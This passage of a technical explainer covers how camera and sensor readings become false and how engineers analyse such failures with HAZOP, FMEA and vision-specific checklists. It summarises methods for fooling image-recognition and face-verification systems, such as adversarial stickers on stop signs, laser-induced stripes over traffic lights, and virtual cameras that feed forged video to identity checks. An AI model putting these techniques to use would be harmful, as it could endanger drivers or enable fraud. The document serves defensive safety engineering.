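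A false picture can originate in the scene, the optics, the image sensor (the light-sensitive chip behind the lens), or the data stream from the chip to the software. Damage to the optics or the chip usually leaves marks in the picture that software can look for, but a staged scene or a substituted stream can produce a sharp, ordinary picture of something that isn't there.

### A false scene in front of a working camera

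Suppose someone hangs a photograph of the closed door between the camera and the open one. A camera records the direction that light comes from, but not how far it has travelled. In the simplest model of a lens, a point X to the side, Y up and Z away appears in the picture at

(f·X/Z, f·Y/Z)

where f is the focal length. Dividing X, Y and Z by the same number changes nothing, so a print 50 centimetres high, one metre from the lens, looks the same as a two-metre door four metres away. The camera correctly records the light that reaches it, and a sharper camera would only record the print in more detail. Software could look for side effects, such as shadows that fail to move when somebody walks past. In an empty, evenly lit store there may be none.

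Some altered scenes fool software without fooling people. A driver who sees a few stickers on a stop sign still sees a stop sign, but image-recognition software may not. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI*, a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, give part of the reason: neural networks often respond to their input almost linearly. Imagine that the software's score for "speed limit" is a weighted sum of a million pixel values, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.00001. If every pixel changes by one grey level in whichever direction raises the score, the total change is

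1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by only √1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01. A designer who tests the software with random noise could therefore overestimate its resistance to a chosen pattern by a factor of a thousand. Stickers change fewer pixels by larger amounts, but their effects on the score also add up.

Eykholt and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. The research model they targeted misclassified the sign in 84.8% of the frames. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks worked every time on particular functions of particular systems, but overall success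 rates were much lower than the earlier research had suggested.

One likely reason is that many commercial systems remember a sign once they have recognised it at a given place. To hide a sign, an attack therefore has to work in every frame until the car has passed. If frames are independent, an attack that works in 95% of them succeeds in 30 consecutive frames only 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21% of the time. The same memory makes it easier to create a sign that doesn't exist, because one mistaken frame is enough. With a 5% chance per frame, the false sign registers at least once in 30 frames about 79% of the time. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so the true figures would be less extreme, but a designer should still expect the memory to reduce missed signs and increase false ones.

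Xing and colleagues count such altered scenes as sensor spoofing, but Xiao and colleagues exclude them from their framework because altering a scene does not exploit any weakness in the sensor.

### Dirt, fog and glare

Trouble in the optics usually reduces the detail in a picture. A speck of mud on the lens is far too close to be in focus, so it appears as a soft grey patch and may cover much of the view. Fog pulls every part of the scene towards the same brightness. The contrast that remains at distance d is

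e^(−3d/V)

where V is the visibility, defined here as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. When V is 100 metres, a car 50 metres ahead keeps about 22% of its contrast with the road. Glare does a different kind of damage. Each pixel can collect only a limited amount of charge, and once the sun has filled it, the pixel gives its maximum value whatever else is in that direction. Increasing the contrast afterwards can help with thin fog, but it can't recover a car from pixels that are all at 255.

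The camera in the cold store is likely to fail when someone opens the door, which is when its reading matters. Warm, humid air reaches a lens at about 5 °C, and water condenses on the glass. If the software can output only "open" or "closed", it has to give one of those answers for a picture of grey mist. The designer could add the answer "can't tell", but would then need a way to recognise pictures that are too unclear to classify.

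### How well software detects a covered or turned camera

Researchers call this problem camera-tamper detection, although some cases have natural causes such as storms and spiders. Detection methods usually compare the current picture with earlier ones from the same camera.

Attarha, Shanmugi and Förster (2026), in *Poster*, built two detectors for a wildlife camera that takes still pictures. Over ten days they collected 3,600 images: 1,800 normal, 600 blurred, 600 rotated and 600 with the lens obstructed. Their rule-based detector needs only eight normal images as references, covering different times of day and weather. It picks out distinctive points in a new image and tries to match them with the references. If too few match, it uses the image's sharpness and spread of brightness to classify it as blurred or empty. If enough match, it calculates how far the view has rotated and raises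 an alarm above 50 degrees. The other detector is a small neural network trained on 2,400 images, half of them abnormal.

The rules classified 90.5% of the 1,200 test images correctly (114 mistakes), and the network 99.75% (three mistakes). But half the test images were abnormal, a far higher share than a real camera would normally produce. If only one image in a thousand were abnormal and the error rates stayed the same, about 1% of the rule-based detector's alarms would be genuine, compared with about 37% of the network's. The 37% figure is based on a single false alarm among 600 normal images, so it could be far off. Because of the 50-degree limit, the rules could also classify an image as normal after somebody turned the cold store's camera by 40 degrees, even if part of the door was out of view.

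Video allows a detector to use changes over time. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, designed one that a maintenance engineer can follow by hand. It calculates two numbers for each frame: the average brightness μ, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the texture g, which is the average difference between neighbouring pixels. It compares them with the averages μ* and g* of recent clean frames, 12 of them in the main experiment. In that experiment the detector reports a covered lens if

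g < 0.45·g*, 20 < |μ − μ*| ≤ 45 and 60 ≤ μ ≤ 120

A cover removes texture and shifts the brightness moderately. The upper limits are meant to exclude events such as the lights going out, but they also exclude a very dark cover. A separate rule reports a sudden change of scene when brightness jumps by more than 80 levels from one frame to the next.

The detector never adds a suspicious frame to its reference. If it did, a cloth left over the lens would make the reference match the covered view after a dozen frames, and the alarm would stop. Ma and colleagues tested a version that adds suspicious frames and found that its alarm did stop while the lens was still covered.

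They also found that an optional feature can disable the main scene-change rule without any sign in normal operation. The feature ignores scene changes for a while after a rapid jump in brightness, to avoid false alarms when someone switches on a lamp. A jump of more than 80 levels should raise the scene-change alarm, but if an engineer sets the feature to act on jumps above 60, every such jump suppresses the alarm first. The threshold for ignoring a jump therefore has to be higher than the threshold for reporting one.

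The table compares results from both groups. The rows count different things (single images, short clips or video frames), so small differences between rows mean little.

| Detector and test material | Tampered cases flagged | Normal cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of Attarha and colleagues, own images | 90.7% | 9.7% |
| Network of Attarha and colleagues, own images | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Detector of Ma and colleagues, 320 artificial clips | 71.3% | 6.9% |
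| Its covered-lens rule, wildlife-camera images | 6.5–19.9% | 0–0.9% |
| Full detector, 4.5 million frames from two surveillance cameras | 2.1–2.8% | 3.9–4.9% |
| Network trained and tested on one of those cameras | 89.0% | 4.9% |
| Same network, tested on the other camera | none, with false alarms held to 5% | up to 5% |

On the surveillance footage, the detector of Ma and colleagues raised alarms on a larger share of normal frames than of tampered ones, so an alarm was not evidence of tampering. Only 22 of the 576 events in that footage were of a kind it was designed to detect, and it caught 41% of those, including two-thirds of the covered lenses. The other events included moved and defocused cameras. Turning a camera often barely changes the average brightness or texture, so a designer who wants to know whether a camera still faces the door would need another method. In the artificial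 clips, the detector flagged 4% of shifted or rotated views, the same rate as for undisturbed ones.

The last two rows matter most for anyone buying such a system. Ma and colleagues adapted a standard image-recognition network to one camera, and it worked well on images that camera took on later days. On images from a different camera, it detected nothing at any setting that kept false alarms to 5%. Attarha and colleagues say their own network would likewise need a new set of faulty images if somebody moved the camera. High accuracy at the manufacturer's test site is therefore weak evidence that a system will work in the cold store, and someone will have to test it there by covering, smearing and turning the installed camera.

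Ma and colleagues' detector raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of footage without tampering, but that result is statistically consistent with a rate of up to 0.33 an hour, or nearly eight a day for one camera. The tampering in the surveillance dataset is simulated, because no public dataset shows people physically interfering with cameras in continuous video.

### The US inquiry into Tesla's cameras

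Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), uses only cameras to see the road. A human driver must supervise it, so when glare or fog blinds the cameras, safety depends on the car warning the driver in time. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether the car gives that warning in time.

NHTSA opened the inquiry on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. Its opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), described the possible defect as a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) now describes the alleged defect as the system's failure to detect its own degraded state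 and to warn the driver appropriately. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents.

Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect degraded camera vision. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The failure to detect impaired vision and the failure to detect the vehicle are connected, because a picture in which glare has hidden the car ahead can look like a picture of an empty road, and the software must judge both the road and the camera from that picture alone.

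Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the November 2023 fatal crash. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

NHTSA has not concluded that a defect exists. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a failure rate, because the number of times FSD encountered glare or fog and warned the driver properly is not public. The crash count is also uncertain. Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented a uniform search for crashes, which NHTSA thinks may have led to under-reporting.

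NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, is a good list of questions for any designer of a camera-health check. The agency asks which visibility conditions Tesla's system cannot recognise. For those it can, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, then to issue an alert, and then to hand over control. It also requests counts of correct detections, missed detections and false alarms. A threshold that reduces false alarms usually increases missed detections, so NHTSA asks what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and what it gave up in exchange.

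One further question is a request for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Another is why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who isn't looking at the screen could miss a silent yellow message, even if the system had correctly detected the problem.

Tesla asked for more time, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, gave it until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions, including those about "Radar Saves Us", the crashes and the reduction of false braking. The other answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA has not announced a recall or the end of the inquiry.

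### Light, sound and radio waves at the image sensor

An outside signal can also disturb the camera when the scene and the lens are both fine. Bright light is the simplest case. A laser or a headlamp can fill the pixels with charge, as the sun does, and leave a white area in the image. Software can easily detect this area but can't recover the part of the scene it hides.

A flickering light can put stripes across a picture, because most cheap cameras expose the picture row by row, a method called a rolling shutter. Suppose a camera reads 1,000 rows in 30 milliseconds, or one row every 0.03 milliseconds, with a very short exposure. A light that flickers 1,000 times a second completes a cycle in one millisecond, during which the camera reads about 33 rows. The picture then shows bright and dark stripes that repeat about every 33 rows, although a person would see a steady glow. An ordinary lamp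 that flickers 100 times a second puts three broad bands across the same picture, and if a dark band crosses the cold store's door, the software may misjudge it.

In *Rolling Colors*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) used the effect to place a coloured stripe over a traffic light in the picture. They tested two recognition systems and five cameras. The laser's highest success rates were 86.25% for making software report a green light as red, and 30% for the more dangerous error of reporting a red light as green. A person would notice the stripe at once. A traffic-light recogniser could also detect it, because nothing in a street normally forms a coloured band across the full width of a picture, but only if its designer adds that check.

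Sound can interfere with a camera through its image stabiliser. Many cameras contain small motion sensors, and the stabiliser shifts the lens or the chip to compensate for shaking. Xiao and colleagues describe how sound near a motion sensor's natural frequency can make it resonate and report movement that isn't happening. The stabiliser then compensates for the false movement and blurs the picture, even though the camera is still. This blur is hard to identify from the picture because it looks like ordinary blur. In the cold store, the motion sensor's readings are a better clue, since a camera bolted to the wall shouldn't be shaking.

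Radio waves can interfere with a camera through its wiring. A wire picks them up best when its length is about a quarter of the wavelength, so a 10-centimetre camera cable is most sensitive to waves 40 centimetres long, or roughly 750 megahertz. Depending on where the interference enters, it can add noise to the pixel values or corrupt the digital data. If the camera sends a checksum with each frame (a short number calculated from the data), the receiver can detect corruption on the cable and discard the frame. A missing reading is easier to deal with than a false one. The checksum can't detect interference that changes the pixel values before the camera calculates the checksum.

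### A frozen or substituted stream

Image data can be wrong without looking damaged. The mildest case is a frozen stream, in which a crashed program keeps sending the last frame. If that frame shows a cold store's door closed, the alarm stays silent even when the door is open, until somebody restarts the camera. A recorder that timestamps each frame on arrival makes the fault harder to notice, because it puts the current time on an old picture.

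Freezing is fairly easy to detect in raw images. Random noise makes some pixels differ between any two exposures, so two identical frames in a row almost certainly mean that the feed has frozen. Video compression weakens this test because it copies unchanged areas from one frame to the next, so a working camera can produce identical frames of a still scene. A small blinking light in the camera's view would distinguish a frozen feed from a still scene.

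The blinking light is weak evidence that the video is live, because an old recording would show it blinking too. A replay of last night's closed door is sharp, correctly lit and apparently filmed from the right direction, so it should pass every tamper detector described above. Software could search for sequences that repeat exactly, but compressing the recording again changes the pixel values enough to defeat that search.

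In remote identity checks, a fraudster can replace the camera input entirely. A bank asks a new customer for a video of their face, compares it with an identity document, and tries to establish that a live person is present. A fraudster can stage the scene by holding a photograph or a mask up to the camera. They can also bypass the camera with a virtual camera, a type of program that many people use for video calls. The operating system treats the program as a camera, but the user chooses what video it supplies. When the bank's software requests camera frames, it can receive a recorded video or a face generated by another program.

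The cold store's owner can lock the camera and its cable away from strangers, but in an identity check the person who may want to cheat owns the device. The bank controls nothing between the lens and its own server, which limits how much better analysis of the picture can help. A common defence is to ask for an unpredictable action, such as reading out four random digits. A recording made in advance has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching, but a fraudster can read out the digits while software animates a face.

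Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing is Living?*, tested commercial face-verification services with synthetic videos. Most of the services' interfaces made no attempt to detect such videos. Of those that did, one caught high-quality fakes but missed low-quality ones. Both the fakes and the defences have changed a great deal since then, so the study is poor evidence about any service today. Still, the mixed result suggests that a detector may respond to the traces of one particular method of forgery, so a service that passes a test against last year's fakes may miss those made by other methods.

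### What a signature on an image proves

If the picture itself can't reveal a substitution, the camera can attach evidence of where the picture came from. In signed capture, the camera holds a secret number, its private key, in a protected chip. When it takes a picture, it calculates a *hash*, a short number that changes unpredictably if even one pixel changes. It then combines the hash with the private key to make a signature:

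signature = Sign(private key, Hash(image, time, settings))

Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the image, but nobody can feasibly make a new valid signature without the private key. A certificate from the manufacturer links the public key to a genuine camera. Several camera makers use a common format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

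A valid signature shows that a device with the key signed exactly these data and that nobody has changed them since. A virtual camera has no such key, so the receiver can reject its video. But the signature does not verify what was in front of the lens. It is still valid if the camera photographs the printed door or a screen showing a forged face, or takes the picture through mud or fog.

A signature alone does not stop a replay, because a picture taken last night still has a valid signature. A timestamp in the signed data helps if the camera's clock is right and nobody can reset it. A stronger method is for the controller to send the camera a fresh random number n with each request and accept only a signature over Hash(image, n) that arrives within, say, two seconds. Nobody could have signed that combination before n existed, so the camera must have made the signature within that window.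 The picture is equally recent only if the camera signs only new exposures.

If the camera's main processor signs the picture after the data have crossed a cable from the image sensor, someone who replaces the data on that cable will get a valid signature for a false picture. Signing on the image sensor itself prevents this.

Published failures of camera signatures have come from extracted keys and from the camera's own functions, not from broken cryptography. In 2010 and 2011 the software company ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from Canon and Nikon cameras and used them to make altered pictures that the manufacturers' own software accepted as original. In September 2025, shortly after Nikon added C2PA signatures to its Z6III camera, a photographer found that the multiple-exposure mode, which overlays one picture on another, could take in an unsigned image from the memory card and sign the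 combination. The camera would then sign content that its own sensor had never recorded, without anyone stealing a key. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued, so photographers who had used the feature honestly also lost their proof that their pictures were authentic.

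## Listing failures part by part: guide words, failure tables and checklists

Engineers discovered many of the faults in thermometers and cameras only after an accident or an attack. To find such faults in a new design, a team can go through its parts one at a time and list the ways each could fail. Safety engineers have two standard methods for this, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP, international standard IEC 61882) and the failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA, IEC 60812). The University of York's *Verification of sensing requirements*, a guide to checking the sensors of robots and autonomous vehicles, lists both as desirable but optional inputs.

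### Guide words

The British company Imperial Chemical Industries developed HAZOP in the 1960s for chemical plants, according to *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026). A team with varied expertise writes down what each part of a system should do, then uses a fixed list of guide words, such as NO, MORE, LESS, REVERSE and OTHER THAN, to think of ways the part could deviate from that. For each deviation that makes sense, the team records its possible causes, its consequences, and which safeguard would prevent or limit the harm. Kang gives the example of a network that should deliver messages in 50 milliseconds on average. MORE suggests a longer delay, and NOT suggests that messages never arrive.

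For a sensor, the team starts with the intended reading, which should mention the true quantity. The wording matters because, as *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains, the method assumes that problems arise only when something departs from the design's intent. Suppose a team had studied the valve light at Three Mile Island and written "the light shows whether the valve has power". The light did that on the day of the accident, so no guide word would have exposed the problem. If they had written "the light shows whether the valve is closed", the guide word OTHER THAN would have led them to ask what else could turn the light off.

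For the cold store, the team could write that once a minute the thermometer reports a number within 0.5 °C of the vaccine's temperature, and that the camera sends a picture of the whole doorway that is at most a few seconds old. The table applies guide words to these two statements. The last column records whether the false reading would look normal to someone checking the log or the screen.

| Guide word and deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Looks normal? |
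|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer, NO: no number arrives | The cable to the controller breaks | The cooler stays off | Treat a blank as a fault and sound an alarm | No |
| Thermometer, MORE: 5 °C too high | A corroded plug adds 2 ohms | The vaccine settles near 0 °C | Use a four-wire connection | Yes |
| Thermometer, LESS: 4 °C too low | Moisture gets into the wiring | The vaccine settles near 9 °C | Compare with a reference thermometer every month | Yes |
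| Thermometer, AS WELL AS: temperature plus interference | Someone uses a radio near the cable | The vaccine is too warm or too cold | Shield the cable and test it near transmitters | Yes |
| Thermometer, PART OF: only the coldest spot | The probe hangs by the cooling outlet | Boxes by the door reach 8 °C | Measure the whole store before choosing a spot | Yes |
| Thermometer, LATE: three hours old | A buffer fills up | The cooler starts at 8.6 °C | Have the thermometer timestamp each reading | At first |
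| Thermometer, REVERSE: falls as the vaccine warms | An installer swaps the thermocouple's wires | The vaccine freezes | Warm the probe by hand and watch the reading | No |
| Thermometer, OTHER THAN: the temperature of an ice pack | The probe slips against the pack | The cooler stays off while the vaccine warms | Fix the probe in place and inspect it | Yes |
| Camera, NO: no picture | The network fails | Nobody learns that the door is open | Report missing pictures as a fault | No |
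| Camera, LESS: too little detail | Water condenses on the lens | The software reports "closed" for a grey mist | Heat the lens and allow the answer "can't tell" | No |
| Camera, PART OF: half the doorway | Someone knocks the camera sideways | The open edge of the door is out of view | Check for a painted mark beside the door | Often |
| Camera, LATE: the same old picture | The camera's program crashes | The door stays open without an alarm | Put a blinking light in view | Yes |
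| Camera, OTHER THAN: a photograph of the closed door | A thief hangs it in front of the lens | The thief enters unseen | Add a switch to the door | Yes |

Software that rejects missing or impossible readings would help with only a few of these rows. Seven of the thirteen readings look entirely normal, including most of those produced by failures that could spoil the whole stock.

The traditional guide words were developed for pipes and tanks, so a team that hears OTHER THAN may not think of a false reading that looks normal. A variant called SHARD, made for computer-based systems, follows data from one function to the next and uses the guide word VALUE for wrong data. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) widens VALUE to cover misinterpreted sensor data and physical actions such as pressing too hard. A team could apply VALUE to each reading twice, first asking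 how the number could be impossible and then how it could be wrong but believable.

The result of a guide-word analysis depends heavily on the participants. According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016), there is no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field, and the number of combinations can become unmanageable. Two sensors with five properties each (such as value, timing and position) and eleven guide words give 110 combinations. Discussing each one for five minutes takes over nine hours.

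### Failure tables and the risk number

In an FMEA, the team goes through the parts and asks how each can fail. Each row of the table gives the part, the *failure mode* (the way it fails), the cause, the effect on the system, and whatever currently prevents or reveals the failure. The team then assigns three ratings from 1 to 10. Severity (S) describes how bad the effect is, and occurrence (O) how often the failure arises. Detection (D) describes how likely the failure is to escape notice, so a 10 means that almost nobody would catch it. The product is the risk priority number:

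RPN = S × O × D

The team works on the failures with the highest scores first. According to *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (2021), the rating tables differ between companies, projects and products, so a score from one company means little at another.

Here are three rows for the cold store, with invented ratings. The last column belongs to a newer method, explained below.

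| Failure mode | Effect | S | O | D | RPN | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thermometer drifts 4 °C low | The whole stock spoils while the log looks normal | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 | High |
| The door camera mists over | Staff notice an open door late and have to check a few boxes | 4 | 6 | 6 | 144 | Medium |
| The probe's wire breaks | The cooler freezes the stock unless someone responds to the alarm | 9 | 3 | 2 | 54 | Low |

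The first two failures have the same score, although one may destroy the stock and the other mostly wastes time. Eighteen combinations of ratings give 144, with severities from 2 to 9. Fixed thresholds don't separate the two failures either. *FMEA Based Risk Assessment of Component Failure Modes in Industrial Radiography* (2016) cites a scheme in which scores below 100 are acceptable, scores from 100 to 150 need corrective action, and higher scores need drastic action. Both failures fall in the middle band, and raising either one's occurrence rating by one point would move it to the top band.

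The multiplication itself is hard to justify, because the ratings are ranks and not amounts. A severity of 8 need not be twice as bad as a severity of 4. Suppose instead that each step on each scale multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor b. The risk is then proportional to

b^S × b^O × b^D = b^(S+O+D)

so the team should add the ratings. The drifting thermometer gets 19 and the misted camera 16. If each step means a doubling, the thermometer's risk is 2³ = 8 times the camera's, and if each step means a factor of ten, it is 1,000 times as large.

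Practitioners know about this problem. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which deals with radiotherapy, describes the scales for occurrence and detection as "highly non-linear" but still multiplies the scores, for consistency and convenience. The possible products also have large gaps between them. No score between 901 and 999 is possible, as *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) points out in an appendix that uses the number to prioritise effort, not to measure risk.

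In 2019 the car industry's US and German associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaces the product of the three ratings with an *action priority* of high, medium or low. The team looks up its ratings in a table that gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. This separates the two failures that tied at 144. A high severity alone doesn't guarantee a high priority. The broken wire is rare and an alarm almost always reveals it, so the table gives it a low priority, which is reasonable only if someone answers the alarm at night.

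Another proposal is to have experts rate failures in words such as "rare" or "severe" and combine the ratings using fuzzy logic, which allows a rating to belong partly to two categories. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Risk Assessment using Fuzzy Theory* (2020) recommends this partly because the usual method of multiplying severity, occurrence and detection treats all three as equally important. Fuzzy ratings represent the experts' uncertainty better, but neither they nor the action-priority table can supply a failure rate that nobody has measured.

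### A checklist for computer vision

A cold store has two sensors and one door, so a small team can list its failures in a day or two. Software that interprets street scenes must handle far more variety. In 2015, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues therefore applied guide words to computer vision in general and published the results in *CV-HAZOP* as a checklist others could adapt.

They first modelled how information travels from a scene to a decision. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, bounces off objects and reaches the camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. They divided this path into seven locations: light sources, medium, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. They chose 52 parameters to describe these locations, such as the transparency of the medium or the exposure of the electronics.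 They also expanded the seven basic guide words to 17 by adding ones about space and time.

The 52 parameters and 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. Some had no sensible meaning and others had several, so the final list had 947 entries. For example, MORE applied to a light source's intensity leads to overexposure. A periodic arrangement of objects, such as a row of identical fence posts, can make software confuse one object with another. A reflecting surface closer than expected can make software mistake a mirrored scene for a real one. At least three authors covered each location, and the work took nine experts a year, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger.

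The team tried out the list on stereo vision, in which software estimates distance by comparing pictures from two cameras side by side. Six experts judged that 289 of the 947 entries applied, 552 did not, and 106 could not be decided from the existing images alone. They then searched three well-known test datasets for at least one example of each relevant hazard. They found 34 of the 289 in the 26 indoor image pairs of Middlebury 2006, 57 in the 23 pairs of Middlebury 2014, and 76 in 194 pairs of street scenes from KITTI. KITTI had over eight times as many images as Middlebury 2014 but only a third more hazards. Interactions between several light sources, effects of the medium, and sensor effects were largely missing from all three datasets.

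The marked areas were harder for software. Across six stereo algorithms and three datasets, the error rate in these areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate for whole images, while the rate in randomly placed boxes of the same size was about the same as for whole images. This confirms that the experts could recognise difficult areas, but how much the checklist helped is unknown because no comparison group of experts worked without it.

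The list's general wording also meant that different analysts could interpret the same entry differently. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, rewrote the list for stereo vision as 117 specific descriptions of what an image must contain. They found 48 of these in the Middlebury, KITTI, Sintel, Freiburg and HCI datasets, while 50 appeared in none. Several of the missing cases were camera faults: dried mud on one lens, a crack across the middle, one camera out of focus, or two cameras delivering the same picture. A system could therefore score well on all five datasets without being tested with mud on one lens.

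In some of the missing cases, the system should report that no reliable answer is possible. Ordinary benchmarks discourage this, because guessing at a difficult picture can only improve the score compared with admitting failure (Zendel, 2023, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*). Zendel's team therefore included pictures that systems should refuse to interpret in WildDash, its collection of road scenes from around the world. WildDash also records which hazards each picture contains, so a developer can calculate how much performance falls in glare, for example. By 2023 the public checklist had grown to 1,470 entries.

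### Failure lists for vehicle cameras

A designer who needs faults in the camera itself can start from a shorter list of 26 failures in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020). Ceccarelli and Secci carried out an FMEA of a car's front camera, which they divided into the lens, the body, the colour filter, the image sensor and the processor that produces the finished picture. They then checked the result against earlier research. The list includes obvious failures, such as rain, ice and a broken lens, and some that would be easy to forget. For example, heat can evaporate the lubricant in a focusing mechanism, and the laser of a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with light) can burn bright lines into the image sensor.

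They did not give the failures risk ratings, because they had no data to base credible ones on. Instead, they wrote software that adds the failures to clean pictures, and tested six object-detection programs on 130 variants, including 25 levels of blur. Such experiments can help with a severity rating by measuring how much each failure impairs detection, but they can't measure how often a lens will crack.

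The list classifies every effect as either "no image" or "altered image". A frozen camera fits neither category, because its picture is unaltered but old. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) includes this case in a list that also covers lidar and radar. It sorts faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. It also provides 94 routines that add the faults to recorded data, 41 of them for cameras. One camera routine repeats the last good picture. Another delays pictures by up to 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 16 metres.

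For the cold store, the designer could run recordings of the open door through these routines and note which faults make the software report "closed". Every such fault needs a safeguard, even if nobody knows its occurrence rating.

### Asking who gains from a false reading

Ceccarelli and Secci limited their list to accidental failures, and none of Possenti and colleagues' five categories covers deliberate interference. Guide words can cover both accidental and deliberate failures, because they describe how a reading is wrong, not why. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis*, for example, uses them to study cyber risks to the gates that release water from a reservoir, including false sensor readings. But a team that thinks only of worn parts will leave deliberate causes out of the causes column, so it helps to ask who would gain from the false reading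 and what access they would need to produce it.

| Who might gain | Reading they would want | Access they would need |
|---|---|---|
| An employee who left the door open overnight | A normal temperature log | A password that allows changes to the log |
| A supplier whose payment depends on a cold delivery | A low temperature for one hour | A few minutes alone with the probe |
| A thief | A closed door | A reachable camera or network cable |
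| A blackmailer who wants to spoil the stock | A temperature several degrees too low | A transmitter nearby or control of the network |

The employee and the supplier already have legitimate reasons to be in the building, so a lock on the outer door won't keep them out. The team also has to ask the first question again whenever somebody finds a new use for the reading, as bettors did with the weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport.

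Deliberate causes don't fit into the occurrence column. *FMEA Based Risk Assessment of Component Failure Modes in Industrial Radiography* describes how a team normally fills in this column from inspection data, maintenance records and experience. This makes sense for wear, because if 2% of a large batch of plugs corroded last year, a similar share will probably corrode this year. Suppose 200 weather stations have run for 20 years without any tampering. The 95% upper confidence limit on the tampering rate is then 3 cases in 4,000 station-years, or one in about 1,300 years for each station. That limit is useless once bets worth thousands of dollars depend on one station's reading.

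An attacker also chooses which failure mode in the table to cause, and will look for the one that does the most harm with the least chance of discovery, whereas accidental faults occur in each mode at its own rate. If the team adds an alarm for disconnected probes, disconnections become less dangerous, but an attacker will shift the reading by 4 °C instead. A detection rating based on accidental faults can therefore be much too optimistic.

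For deliberate causes, the team could leave the occurrence rating blank and compare the cost of an attack with the possible gain. A portable heater costs little compared with a payout of $14,000. The team may be able to reduce the gain, for instance by basing the supplier's payment on several thermometers, or restrict access to the probe. No team can guard against everyone, and Kang considers it unrealistic to expect a driverless car to cope with another car that deliberately tries to crash into it. If the team records which attackers it has decided not to guard against, someone can reconsider the decision when circumstances change.

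### Harmless failures that cause harm together

In all these lists, designers normally consider one fault per row and assume that everything else works. If the cold store's thermometer reads 1 °C too low, for example, the vaccine still never passes 7 °C, so the team marks the row as harmless.

In another row, condensation on the lens hides an open door, and the boxes beside the door become 1.5 °C warmer than the probe. With an accurate thermometer and the usual swing of one degree, they reach at most 5 + 1 + 1.5 = 7.5 °C, so this failure is harmless too. If both failures occur on the same night, the boxes reach 8.5 °C. Neither row contains that result, and even a more careful team would miss it if they considered only one failure at a time.

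The flaw in Nikon's camera signatures also came from a combination, in this case of two legitimate functions. No part was broken, so a list of broken parts would not have revealed it.

Checking every combination of faults quickly becomes impractical. The thirteen rows of the cold-store table make 78 pairs, which a patient team could discuss, but the original 947 entries of the computer-vision checklist make 447,931. Possenti and colleagues give combined faults their own category, which includes cracked lenses that let in moisture. But they derived these combinations from the single faults in their list, not from recorded incidents, and their software includes only three for cameras. The other 38 camera routines could form 703 pairs, although some would make no physical sense. The software applies at most one routine to each picture, so a designer who wants to test another pair has to write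 a new routine for it.

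## Working back from the harm to the false reading

In HAZOP and FMEA, designers start with a part and ask what happens if it fails, so the combinations of failures soon become too many to check. Designers can also start with a harm, such as spoiled vaccine, and ask which readings could have led to it. This lets them skip the failures that can't do harm and see how large an error must be before it matters.

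### How large an error the cold store can tolerate

Van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000), in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, developed a formal version of this approach called obstacle analysis. An *obstacle* is a condition that, if it occurs, stops the system from meeting a goal. The goal can be a requirement or an assumption about a sensor. If Dom stands for everything the designer knows about the system's surroundings, O is an obstacle to R when

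O, Dom ⊨ not R

and O does not contradict Dom. The second condition excludes events that can't happen.

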